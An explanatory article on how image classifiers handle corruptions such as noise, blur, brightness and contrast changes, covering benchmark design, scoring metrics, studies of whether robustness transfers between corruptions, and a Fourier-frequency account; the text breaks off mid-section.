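# Whether robustness to one kind of distribution shift transfers to others, and why worst-shift accuracy is harder to raise than the average

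## Distribution shifts, corruption families and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "bus". Developers train it on labelled photographs, adjusting its internal parameters until its outputs mostly match the labels, and then test it on photographs they held back. Its clean accuracy is the share of these unaltered test photographs that it labels correctly. Clean accuracy is a good guide to accuracy in use only if the pictures the classifier is used on resemble the training pictures. A difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift.

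Fog in front of a car's camera is an everyday case. In October 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation of Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" driver-assistance system. Its summary of the first phase, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), counts nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. The system relies on cameras alone, and NHTSA wrote that its performance degrades significantly in glare or when something in the air obscures the view. NHTSA alleges a narrower defect, which is that the software failed to detect the degraded view and warn the driver. The agency's follow-up letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving. Whether a foggy road is a distribution shift for a particular model depends on how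 many foggy roads were in its training data.

Researchers sort distribution shifts by what changes. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*, distinguish covariate shift (a change in the images), label shift (a change in how often each label occurs) and concept shift (a change in the link between image and label). Fog is a covariate shift because it changes the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, but not the probability of each label given the image, $P(Y \mid X)$. For example, the correct label for a bus is still "bus" when the

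 photo is foggy.

A corruption is a covariate shift that experimenters create by applying a fixed or random operation to clean images. Every corrupted image has a clean original with the same label, so any loss of accuracy comes from the operation. Natural shifts seldom allow the cause to be isolated this way. For example, scans from a second hospital may differ in both the equipment and the patients.

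### Four operations on an image

Let $x$ be an image, represented as a grid of pixel values from 0 (dark) to 1 (full intensity) for each colour channel.

Gaussian noise turns an image $x$ into $x + \sigma\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ contains an independent standard normal draw for each pixel value and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The picture looks grainy, like a photograph taken in dim light.

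Blur turns $x$ into $h * x$, the convolution of the image with a kernel $h$. The kernel is a small grid of weights that sum to 1, and each new pixel is a weighted average of the old pixel and its neighbours:

$$(h * x)(i,j) = \sum_{u,v} h(u,v)\, x(i-u,\, j-v).$$

A blur kernel with equal weights over a disk imitates an out-of-focus lens, while one whose weights follow a bell curve produces Gaussian blur. Both soften edges and remove fine texture.

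A brightness change adds the same constant $b$ to every pixel, turning $x$ into $x + b$. If $b$ is positive, the picture becomes paler, as in an overexposed photograph.

A contrast change turns $x$ into $m + a(x - m)$, where $m$ is the mean pixel value and $a$ is below 1. Every pixel moves toward the mean, so the picture becomes flatter and greyer while its overall brightness stays the same. *TSS* (2020), a paper on proving that a classifier's output cannot change under such operations, instead models contrast as multiplying every pixel by a positive factor. A factor below 1 darkens the picture as well as flattening it.

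These operations affect neighbouring pixels differently. Suppose two neighbours have values 0.4 and 0.6 in an image with mean 0.5. Adding $b = 0.1$ gives 0.5 and 0.7, leaving the gap between them unchanged. Lowering contrast with $a = 0.4$ gives 0.46 and 0.54, shrinking every gap in the image by the same proportion. Noise with $\sigma = 0.08$ changes each pixel independently, so the gap may widen, narrow or occasionally reverse. The effect of blur depends on the surrounding pixels. If the two values fill large adjacent areas, blur changes little except at the border, but it fades a fine checkerboard of the same values to an even grey.

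### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

The standard test sets for corruptions come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built ImageNet-C by corrupting the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C is the same idea applied to CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes. Both cover 15 corruption types in four families:

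- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (stray pixels, as from bit errors).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog, brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression.

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted versions of each test image. Where possible, the operation also varies between images, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. The ImageNet-C images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has a little JPEG damage.

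The grouping of corruptions into families is a convention. Hendrycks and Dietterich put brightness under weather, because daylight varies, while Wang and colleagues put it under digital effects. A claim that robustness carries over "within a family" therefore depends partly on whose grouping is used. Hendrycks and Dietterich's main test has fifteen corruption types, which do not include plain Gaussian blur. They also supply one extra type per family (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter, saturation) so that researchers can tune a method without using the main test. Wang and colleagues count these extras in the CIFAR version, which gives 19 types.

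The same severity level can mean a different amount of corruption on different datasets. The settings below come from yamle, a Python library that adapts the original authors' corruption code.

| Operation | Parameter | ImageNet-size images, severity 1 to 5 | CIFAR-size images, severity 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | $\sigma$ | 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26, 0.38 | 0.04, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 |
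| Defocus blur | disk radius, pixels | 3, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 1.5 |
| Brightness | $b$ | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3 |
| Contrast | $a$ | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 | 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.15 |

Severity 3 on CIFAR-size images uses the same noise $\sigma$ and contrast factor as severity 1 on ImageNet-size images. At the harshest ImageNet setting, $a = 0.05$, the contrast corruption shrinks the full range from 0 to 1 to a twentieth of its width, or about 13 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The code differs slightly from the formulas. It clips results to the range from 0 to 1, so brightening turns pale areas pure white and erases their detail. It also adds $b$ to the "value" of each colour (the largest of its red, green and blue components), whereas the simple formula adds $b$ to all three components.

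Equal severity levels are not comparable across datasets or corruption types. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested vision-language models and found that mild glass blur can reduce accuracy more than a strong reduction in brightness does.

### Why the test corruptions stay out of training

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed the benchmark to measure how well a model handles corruptions it has not seen in training. A model trained on the fifteen test types may improve on them without improving on others, which would lead its developers to overestimate its robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore discourage training on the test corruptions and ask researchers who do it to state this clearly. They allow standard augmentation, such as cropping and mirroring, and training on other distortions, such as uniform noise. An earlier version of the paper, *Benchmarking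 Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), prohibited training on any of the 75 test corruptions.

Training on Gaussian noise seems to conflict with this rule, because Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen corruptions. The result on Gaussian noise then reflects training on that same corruption. Shot noise and impulse noise are similar to Gaussian noise, so good results on them are weaker evidence of general robustness than good results on blur or fog. An average over all fifteen combines these cases, so the separate figures are needed to interpret it fairly.

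For many current models, the rule no longer guarantees that the test corruptions are unseen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of images from the web, for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and easily found pictures with similar damage. Training on such data exposes models to blur and compression artefacts, so their accuracy on ImageNet-C may reflect that exposure more than any ability to handle something new. Li and colleagues built six deliberately artificial distortions to avoid this problem. Whether a corruption is unseen depends on the model's training data as well as the test set, so the cleanest experiments on transfer are still those in which the researchers control the training images, even when the models are small by current standards.

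### Average accuracy, mCE and worst-shift accuracy

Let $A_{c,s}(f)$ be the accuracy of classifier $f$ on test images under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Its accuracy on the corruption as a whole is the mean over the five severities:

$$A_c(f) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{c,s}(f).$$

For a set $C$ of corruptions, average accuracy and worst-shift accuracy are then

$$A_{\text{avg}}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} A_c(f), \qquad A_{\text{worst}}(f) = \min_{c \in C} A_c(f).$$

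A stricter version of worst-shift accuracy treats each of the 75 pairs of corruption and severity as a separate shift and takes the lowest accuracy among them. Saxena and colleagues, who warn that a mean can hide failures in the tail, report a related measure, the worst-case drop, which is clean accuracy minus this strict worst-shift accuracy. A model can therefore shrink its worst-case drop just by doing worse on clean images.

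Hendrycks and Dietterich's own summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. With $E_{c,s} = 1 - A_{c,s}$ for the error rate, they divide a model's error on each corruption by that of a baseline model and average the ratios:

$$\text{mCE}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(f)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{c,s}(\text{baseline})}.$$

Papers usually report the result as a percentage, so the baseline scores 100, and lower is better. Dividing by the baseline's error adjusts for differences in difficulty between corruptions. For ImageNet-C the baseline is AlexNet, an early deep network, which misclassifies 56.5% of brightness-changed images and 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise. A model whose error rate is ten percentage points lower on each would score 46.5/56.5, or 82%, for brightness and 78.6/88.6, or 89%, for noise, so the same improvement lowers the score more on the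 easier corruption.

Papers choose their own baselines for mCE. For CIFAR-10-C, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) uses a WideResNet without robustness training. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of handwritten Tamil characters, uses VGG16-BN. An mCE of 80 may therefore describe quite different models in different papers. If the baseline is always wrong, mCE equals the plain average error. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from every term before dividing, so it measures how far accuracy falls under corruption rather than how accurate the model is on clean images.

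Average accuracy and mCE both follow from a decision about what corruption robustness is. Hendrycks and Dietterich define it as an average-case quantity,

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\Big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\Big],$$

the probability of a correct label $y$ for an image $x$ from the clean distribution $\mathcal{D}$, averaged over corruptions. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, which they write as

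$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p < r}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(x+\delta) = y\big).$$

Here $\delta$ is a perturbation and $r$ is a small limit on its size. In practice an attacker picks a new $\delta$ for each image, tailored to the particular classifier, although the formula as written applies one $\delta$ to all images. Fog and sensor noise do not come from an attacker of this kind.

Like adversarial accuracy, worst-shift accuracy is a minimum, but it is taken over a short list of corruptions that were not chosen to fool the classifier being tested. The average depends on how each corruption is weighted. Ideally the weights would match how often each corruption occurs in the world, but the benchmark weights all fifteen equally, and few real cameras would encounter them equally often. A minimum needs no weights, but it is very sensitive to which corruptions are on the list, since one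 sufficiently hard corruption can determine the score alone. Two models can also change places in the ranking when the score changes from average to worst.

### Transfer as a difference from a baseline

High accuracy on a corruption does not show that robustness transferred to it, because the model might have managed it anyway. Transfer is a comparison. Let $f_0$ be a model with ordinary training and $f_t$ the same model with added training on corruption $t$. For any other corruption $c$, the transfer from $t$ to $c$ is

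$$T_{t \to c} = A_c(f_t) - A_c(f_0), \qquad c \neq t.$$

Transfer is positive if the difference is above zero and negative if it is below, meaning the training lowered accuracy on $c$. No transfer means the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. On 10,000 test images, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about half a point, and variation between training runs adds further error. Every such comparison should also report clean accuracy. If the added training lowers clean accuracy by two points, a two-point loss under brightness change may reflect that same drop rather than an effect specific to brightness.

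Some invented numbers put the definitions together. A model receives noise training, and its accuracies before and after are as follows.

| | Noise | Blur | Brightness | Contrast | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50 | 60 | 85 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| After | 75 | 66 | 85 | 38 | 66 | 38 |

The 25-point gain on noise is the direct effect of the training. The training also transfers to blur, where accuracy rises by 6 points, but it doesn't change accuracy on brightness and lowers accuracy on contrast by 7 points. Average accuracy rises by 6 points, while worst-shift accuracy falls by 7.

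When a real model becomes robust to one kind of shift, on which other shifts does its accuracy rise, stay level or fall, and why? Why is accuracy on the worst shift so much harder to raise than the average over all shifts?

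## Training on one corruption and testing on another

The most direct test of transfer is to train one model on each corruption and test every model on every corruption. For the fifteen main corruptions of ImageNet-C, this takes fifteen models, plus a baseline with ordinary training. The results form a table of 225 accuracies, with a row for each training corruption and a column for each test corruption. The training and test corruptions differ in the 210 cells off the diagonal. For each of these cells, the transfer $T_{t \to c}$ from training corruption $t$ to test corruption $c$ is the accuracy in the cell minus the baseline's accuracy on $c$.

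The two cells for a pair of corruptions can differ. Training on noise might help with blur, for example, even if training on blur doesn't help with noise. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) combines the two cells into one score, which is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 for corruptions with unrelated robustness. The score helps identify redundant corruptions in a benchmark, but it can't go below 0. If training on either corruption reduces robustness to the other, the pair gets the same score as two corruptions that have no effect on each other. The separate cells are more useful for finding where training reduces robustness.

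Training on a corruption is an easy way to improve accuracy on that same corruption. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18, a small convolutional network (one that scans the image with learned filters), on CIFAR-10. They repeated each experiment ten times. After training on clean images, the network labelled only about 25% of test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise had turned a fifth of the pixels black or white. Adding the same noise to 10 to 20% of the training images raised this to about 91% and barely changed clean accuracy. For strong Gaussian blur, the same approach raised accuracy from about 20% to above 80%. The study tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption used in its training, so it doesn't show whether these gains transfer to other corruptions.

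Good results on the same corruption a network was trained on can look like general robustness. In *AR2*, Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025) repair an ordinary trained network for one corruption at a time. They alternate between training it to rely on the same regions of a picture whether the picture is clean or corrupted, and ordinary training on both versions. On CIFAR-10-C they report a mean corruption error (mCE) of 30.4, against 94.2 before the repair and 42.5 for AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of image operations. But the 30.4 comes from fifteen networks, each tested on the corruption it was repaired for, while the AugMix score comes from a single network. Anyone using the fifteen networks would first have to work out which corruption a picture has.

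### Two kinds of noise with no transfer between them

The best-known failure of transfer is between uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise, which look much alike to people. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories such as dog, chair and airplane, so random guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, from scratch nine times, once on ordinary colour images and once on each of eight distortions. The distortions were greyscale, low contrast, blur, high-pass filtering (which keeps edges and removes broad areas of light and dark), phase noise (which scrambles where the parts of the pattern line up), rotation, uniform noise and salt-and-pepper noise. If a distortion had several strengths, they picked one of the strengths used in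 testing at random for each training image.

People in a laboratory saw distorted images for a fifth of a second each and picked one of the 16 categories. The specialised networks beat the human participants by a large margin on the distortions the networks were trained on, though there were no human data for salt-and-pepper noise. Compared with training on ordinary images, training on one distortion slightly raised accuracy on another in a few cases and lowered it in others. On each of the two noises, every network trained on something else stayed close to chance, including the network trained on the other noise.

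The way Geirhos and colleagues made the two noises rules out some explanations. Both start by converting the image to greyscale and reducing its contrast to 30%,

$$x' = 0.3\,x + 0.35,$$

which puts every pixel between 0.35 and 0.65. Uniform noise then adds an independent random number between $-w$ and $w$ to each pixel. Salt-and-pepper noise instead turns each pixel black or white with probability $p$ and leaves the others alone. Since the greyscale and the low contrast are common to both, the failure must come from the noise itself.

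One possible reason is that salt-and-pepper noise sets the damaged pixels to exactly 0 or 1 and leaves the rest intact, so a network could learn to ignore the extremes and recognise the object from the remaining pixels. This shortcut does not work for uniform noise, which shifts nearly every pixel by a modest amount. Geirhos and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it illustrates how a network could become very good at handling one kind of noise without learning anything that helps with another.

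Two features of the experiment limit what can be learned from the off-diagonal cells. First, accuracy near chance can hardly fall further, so the noise columns could show a benefit but almost no harm. Second, the distorted images replaced the ordinary ones in training instead of being added to them. For example, the two noise specialists trained only on grey images at 30% contrast. If such a network does badly on another distortion, the lack of ordinary photographs in its training may be part of the reason.

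Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks half on uniform noise and half on another distortion. These networks did better than the single-distortion networks, even on a few distortions they hadn't been trained on. But they also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100, and a network trained on uniform noise alone improved with the longer schedule too. Geirhos and colleagues think the extra training may account for most of the mixed networks' improvement.

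In their last test, which is harder to explain away, they trained two networks on every kind of image except one of the two noises. That left eight kinds, including ordinary photographs and the other noise, and both networks reached high accuracy on all eight. On the omitted noise they scored 11 to 14%, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The varied training had closed at most about an eighth of the gap between chance and that network's accuracy. Other researchers have since run similar leave-one-out tests on CIFAR-10-C and on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits.

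The noisy images still contain enough information to recognise the objects, since people chose the right category about 75% of the time at $w = 0.1$. When the uniform noise was strong, an ordinary ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, labelled almost every image "bottle".

### Blur and noise in a vision transformer

These networks are old for the field, and Geirhos and colleagues trained them from scratch on a fairly small dataset. A larger pretrained model might behave differently. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) tested ViT-B/16, a vision transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures. It divides each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and combines information from all of them through a mechanism called attention.

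Gao and colleagues made six training sets of 10,000 images each, three with Gaussian blur and three with Gaussian noise at increasing strengths. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model, here for at most ten passes through the data. The word "adversarial" in the paper's title is misleading, because these are ordinary corruptions, not ones chosen to fool the model.

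Gao and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 new images. On blurred images, the original model scored 64.9%. Fine-tuning on weak, medium and strong blur raised this to 72.5%, 74.4% and 75.3%. Models fine-tuned on noise improved similarly on noisy images. But the researchers saw "minimal to no changes" when they tested blur-tuned models on strong noise or noise-tuned models on strong blur. Accuracy on clean images also barely changed. They conclude that fine-tuning on one family of corruptions does not improve robustness to another, but does not reduce it either.

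With 1,000 test images, "no change" still leaves room for a modest effect. The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.65 \times 0.35}{1000}} \approx 0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points at 65% accuracy. If two models took the test on separate samples, the difference between them would have a standard error of about 2.1 points and a 95% margin of about 4.2 points either way. Using the same images for both models is more precise, because only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference. If these make up a share $d$ of the test set, the standard error for a small difference is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. For example, if the models disagree in this way on 10% of the images, it is 1 point and the margin is about 2 points.

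So the test could have missed a transfer of roughly 2 to 4 points in either direction. It is still good evidence against a transfer close in size to the direct gain on blur, which was 10.4 points, far too large to be sampling error.

Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption and noise a high-frequency one. Frequency here means how quickly brightness varies across the picture, so a clear sky is mostly low frequency, while grass and fine grain are high frequency. The label is a little confusing for blur, which removes high frequencies and leaves low ones mostly intact.

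Gao and colleagues also found that, on corrupted images, the fine-tuned models arrived at the correct label in an earlier layer than the original did. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to compare the features of clean and blurred versions of a picture. Fine-tuning on blur barely changed how similar these features were. This suggests that the model got better at using features it already had, which would fit the lack of transfer. The evidence is weak, though, because the comparison covers only one layer near the end of the network.

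### Families in the table and in the weights

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested corruptions beyond blur and noise in an appendix to *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They trained ResNet-50s on the full 1,000-class ImageNet with single corruptions or small sets of them, drawing a random severity for each image. The models mostly became robust only to the corruptions they were trained on. Taori and colleagues mention some cases of transfer but treat them as exceptions.

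Even when a model is trained and tested on the same corruption, the training and test images may not match exactly, because the saved ImageNet-C files are JPEG-compressed. Taori and colleagues tested many corruptions both as saved JPEG files and applied in memory, since compression alone can change accuracy considerably.

In *Robust Weight Signatures*, Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023) trained a separate network for each of 19 corruptions at the highest severity, all starting from the same pretrained weights (the numbers that training adjusts). They measured the gains for every pairing of training and test corruption, and also compared how each kind of training changed the weights. Their table of gains is for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The gains roughly follow the four families of Hendrycks and Dietterich. Training on one corruption tends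 to help with similar ones, but may even reduce robustness to corruptions from other families.

To compare the weights, let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the starting weights, $\theta_{\text{std}}$ the weights after training on clean images and $\theta_c$ the weights after training on corruption $c$. The two training runs moved the weights by

$$v_{\text{base}} = \theta_{\text{std}} - \theta_{\text{init}}, \qquad v_c = \theta_c - \theta_{\text{init}}.$$

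Some of $v_c$ comes from learning the classification task itself, which clean training does as well. Cai and colleagues remove that part by subtracting the projection of $v_c$ onto $v_{\text{base}}$:

$$\text{RWS}_c = v_c - P_{v_{\text{base}}}(v_c).$$

They call what remains the robust weight signature of corruption $c$. The cosine similarity of two signatures is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

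The signatures group into the same families as the accuracies. They are also fairly stable across datasets. For the same corruption, signatures from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) have similarities above 0.5, some reaching 0.8. For most corruptions, the average similarity to the others is between 0.1 and 0.2. Two corruptions picked at random therefore tend to change the weights in mostly unrelated ways, as one would expect if training on one does little for the other.

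The signatures account for most of the specialists' gain in robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, the ordinary VGG-16 averaged 23.6% over the 19 corruptions. Adding the matching signature to only its first five layers raised the average to 44.7% without further training. The fully trained specialists averaged 51.6%, each on its own corruption. Both methods require knowing which corruption is present, as do the repaired networks of Zhang and colleagues. A single network trained on all 19 corruptions does not require this, but it averaged 43.6%, and its clean accuracy was 52.1%, down from 61.3%.

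The results differ most on whether training on one corruption lowers accuracy on others. Geirhos and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found that it can. Gao and colleagues saw no such loss, and Zhang and colleagues found that their repairs rarely reduced robustness to other corruptions. The training recipes may explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues started from a finished network and kept clean images in the training mix, and Gao and colleagues fine-tuned only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues trained from scratch on distorted images alone, and Cai and colleagues used the harshest severity throughout. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this explanation, but the training method seems to cause at least part of the loss in accuracy on other corruptions.

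### Transfer among different kinds of noise

If transfer is mostly limited to families, it should be easy to find among different kinds of random noise. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, tested this with noise that they could vary systematically. They add a random perturbation $\delta$ to the image and limit its size, measured by the $p$-norm:

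$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p} \le \varepsilon.$$

When $p$ is small, the noise changes a few pixel values a lot and most very little, and as $p$ grows, the changes become more even. $L_\infty$ noise adds an independent uniform draw between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value, much like the uniform noise of Geirhos and colleagues. $L_2$ noise resembles Gaussian noise. The special case $L_0$ sets a random fraction of the pixel values to 0 or 1, which is close to salt-and-pepper noise.

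Siedel and colleagues trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They tested them on the 19 standard corruptions and reported the average error with and without the four noise types (Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle). The change on the noise types alone can be calculated from these two averages. The table shows changes in accuracy relative to ordinary training, in percentage points, averaged over the three types of network. The CIFAR columns also average over the two CIFAR datasets.

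| Training noise | CIFAR: clean | CIFAR: 4 noise types | CIFAR: 15 other types | Tiny ImageNet: clean | Tiny ImageNet: 4 noise types | Tiny ImageNet: 15 other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | −0.3 | +17.7 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +4.0 | −0.1 |
| $L_{0.5}$ | −1.1 | +22.7 | +1.7 | +0.1 | +3.0 | −0.5 |
| $L_2$ | −1.1 | +13.1 | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.8 | −0.8 |
| $L_\infty$ | −1.5 | +11.8 | +0.3 | −0.8 | +3.8 | −2.2 |
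| Mixture of $L_0$, $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ | −1.8 | +43.6 | +4.8 | −0.4 | +10.6 | +0.7 |

On the CIFAR datasets, training on a single kind of noise raised accuracy by 12 to 23 points on the noise corruptions and by less than 2 points on the others. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains on noise were much smaller, and average accuracy on the other corruptions fell slightly in every case. An average over all 19 corruptions would hide this split. $L_2$ training on CIFAR raised this average by 3.7 points, mostly because of gains on the four noise corruptions.

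Mixing several kinds of noise (last row) did better, raising average accuracy on the non-noise corruptions by nearly 5 points on CIFAR and by less than 1 on Tiny ImageNet. Siedel and colleagues found gains on most of the individual types. The gain on non-noise corruptions was still about a ninth of the gain on noise for CIFAR, and a smaller fraction for Tiny ImageNet.

Making the training noise stronger did not lower error on other kinds of corruption. DenseNet, one of the networks tested, had an average error of 46.2% on the non-noise corruptions of CIFAR-100 after ordinary training. Training with weak $L_2$ noise lowered this to 45.7%, but stronger $L_2$ noise brought it back up to 46.4%. The stronger noise also raised error on clean images to 29.0%, from 23.2% after ordinary training. The gap between clean and corrupted accuracy shrank from 23.0 points to 17.4 only because the network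 got worse on clean images.

Within the noise family, robustness transferred well among all the norms except $L_0$. Networks trained on $L_{0.5}$ noise even did better on $L_\infty$ noise than networks trained on $L_\infty$ noise. Training on $L_0$ noise worked very well for $L_0$ noise but less well than the other kinds of training for everything else, and no other single noise gave much protection against $L_0$. Siedel and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. Random perturbations from neighbouring norms, such as $L_1$ and $L_2$, often fall in the same region of the space of possible images, so training on one is almost the same as training on the other, whereas $L_0$ and $L_2$ perturbations almost never overlap.

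This matches the failure to transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise that Geirhos and colleagues found, since those noises are close to $L_0$ and $L_\infty$ respectively. It also agrees with the weight signatures of Cai and colleagues, in which impulse noise, also related to salt-and-pepper, is consistently among the corruptions least similar to the rest. Three studies using different networks and methods therefore found the same type of noise to be an outlier among noise corruptions.

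Overall, the tables suggest that training on a corruption brings large gains on that corruption and usually on its close relatives. The effect on other families is small, absent or negative, although carefully tuned noise has produced wider gains. Belonging to the same family does not guarantee transfer. Salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise are both types of noise, but training on one can help as little with the other as with a corruption from a different family.

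## How image frequencies explain gains on some corruptions and losses on contrast and fog

Corruptions can be grouped by cause, into families such as noise, blur and weather, or by the kind of detail they damage. Noise mainly spoils fine detail, while fog and low contrast mainly alter broad areas of light and dark. If noise training makes a network rely less on fine detail and more on broad areas, it should raise accuracy on noisy pictures and lower it on foggy ones. Yin and colleagues proposed this explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* and tested it by measuring which detail each corruption changes and which detail each network depends on.

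### An image as a sum of waves

Any greyscale picture is a sum of striped patterns with different widths, directions and strengths. Each pattern is a wave of brightness, and its spatial frequency is the number of light-to-dark cycles across the picture. A colour picture is three such sums, one for each colour channel.

The discrete Fourier transform gives the strength of each wave. For an image $x$ of $N$ by $N$ pixels, it is

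$$X(u,v) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(m,n)\, e^{-2\pi i (um+vn)/N},$$

where $u$ and $v$ count the cycles down and across the picture. Each $X(u,v)$ is a complex number. Its magnitude is the strength of the wave, and its angle, the phase, sets where the light and dark stripes fall. At zero frequency there are no stripes, and $X(0,0)$ is just $N$ times the mean pixel value. The energy of a wave is $|X(u,v)|^2$. The energies of all the waves add up to the sum of the squared pixel values, so it makes sense to ask what share of a picture's energy lies at high frequencies.

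Natural photographs have little high-frequency content, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values and large areas such as walls and skies produce strong, slow waves. The weak high frequencies are still useful for classification. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet pictures after removing nearly everything except fine detail. Accuracy was above 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the pictures. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the pictures were shapeless patches of colour, and accuracy was above 30%. A network can therefore use either frequency range, and a corruption that spoils one may leave the other usable.

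### Where each corruption changes the picture

Let $D(u,v)$ be the Fourier transform of $c(x) - x$, the change that a corruption $c$ makes to an image $x$. If we ignore the clipping of pixel values to the range from 0 to 1, we can get $D$ directly from the formulas for the four basic operations.

A contrast change replaces $x$ with $m + a(x-m)$, so the change is $-(1-a)(x-m)$ and

$$D(u,v) = -(1-a)\,X(u,v) \quad \text{for } (u,v) \neq (0,0).$$

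$D$ is 0 at zero frequency because the mean stays the same. At all other frequencies, the change is a weaker copy of the picture's spectrum. Since the picture is mostly low frequency, the change is too.

A brightness change adds $b$ to every pixel. This gives $D(0,0) = Nb$ and zero everywhere else, so brightness touches only the zero frequency.

Blur multiplies each wave by a factor $K(u,v)$ that depends on the kernel (exactly so if the picture wraps around at its borders):

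$$D(u,v) = \big(K(u,v) - 1\big)\,X(u,v).$$

The kernel's weights sum to 1, so $K$ is 1 at zero frequency. It stays close to 1 for slow waves, which hardly vary across the kernel, and falls toward 0 for fast ones. For Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of $s$ pixels, $K = e^{-2\pi^2 s^2 f^2}$, where $f$ is the frequency in cycles per pixel.

Gaussian noise has the same expected energy, $\sigma^2$, at every frequency. Engineers call such noise white, by analogy with white light.

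To see how much these formulas differ, suppose an image contains only two waves, a low-frequency one with strength 10 and a high-frequency one with strength 1.

| Corruption | Change in low wave | Change in high wave | Share of the change's energy at high frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast halved | 5 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Mild blur, keeping 95% of the low wave and 20% of the high | 0.5 | 0.8 | 72% |
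| Strong blur, keeping 50% of the low wave and none of the high | 5 | 1 | 4% |
| White noise of strength 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

For halved contrast, the high wave's share is $0.5^2/(5^2 + 0.5^2) \approx 0.01$, and for mild blur it is $0.8^2/(0.5^2 + 0.8^2) \approx 0.72$. White noise splits its energy evenly between low and high frequencies, but it is a tenth as strong as the low wave and as strong as the high one. Researchers call noise a high-frequency corruption because, relative to natural images, it is stronger at high frequencies.

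The strong blur in the table is mostly a low-frequency change because it removes much of the strong, slow wave. Real blurs can also weaken slow waves. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a common input size, Gaussian blur with $s = 1$ keeps 96% of a wave with ten cycles across the picture, but blur with $s = 4$ keeps only 53%. Whether blur counts as a high-frequency corruption therefore depends on its strength.

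Fog adds a smooth, cloudy pattern to the image and washes out what is underneath. Yin and colleagues measured the average change that each corruption in CIFAR-10-C makes to an image, and found that fog and contrast mainly change low frequencies.

### Noise training and the Fourier heat map

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to the test images:

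$$\tilde{x} = x + r\,v\,U_{i,j}.$$

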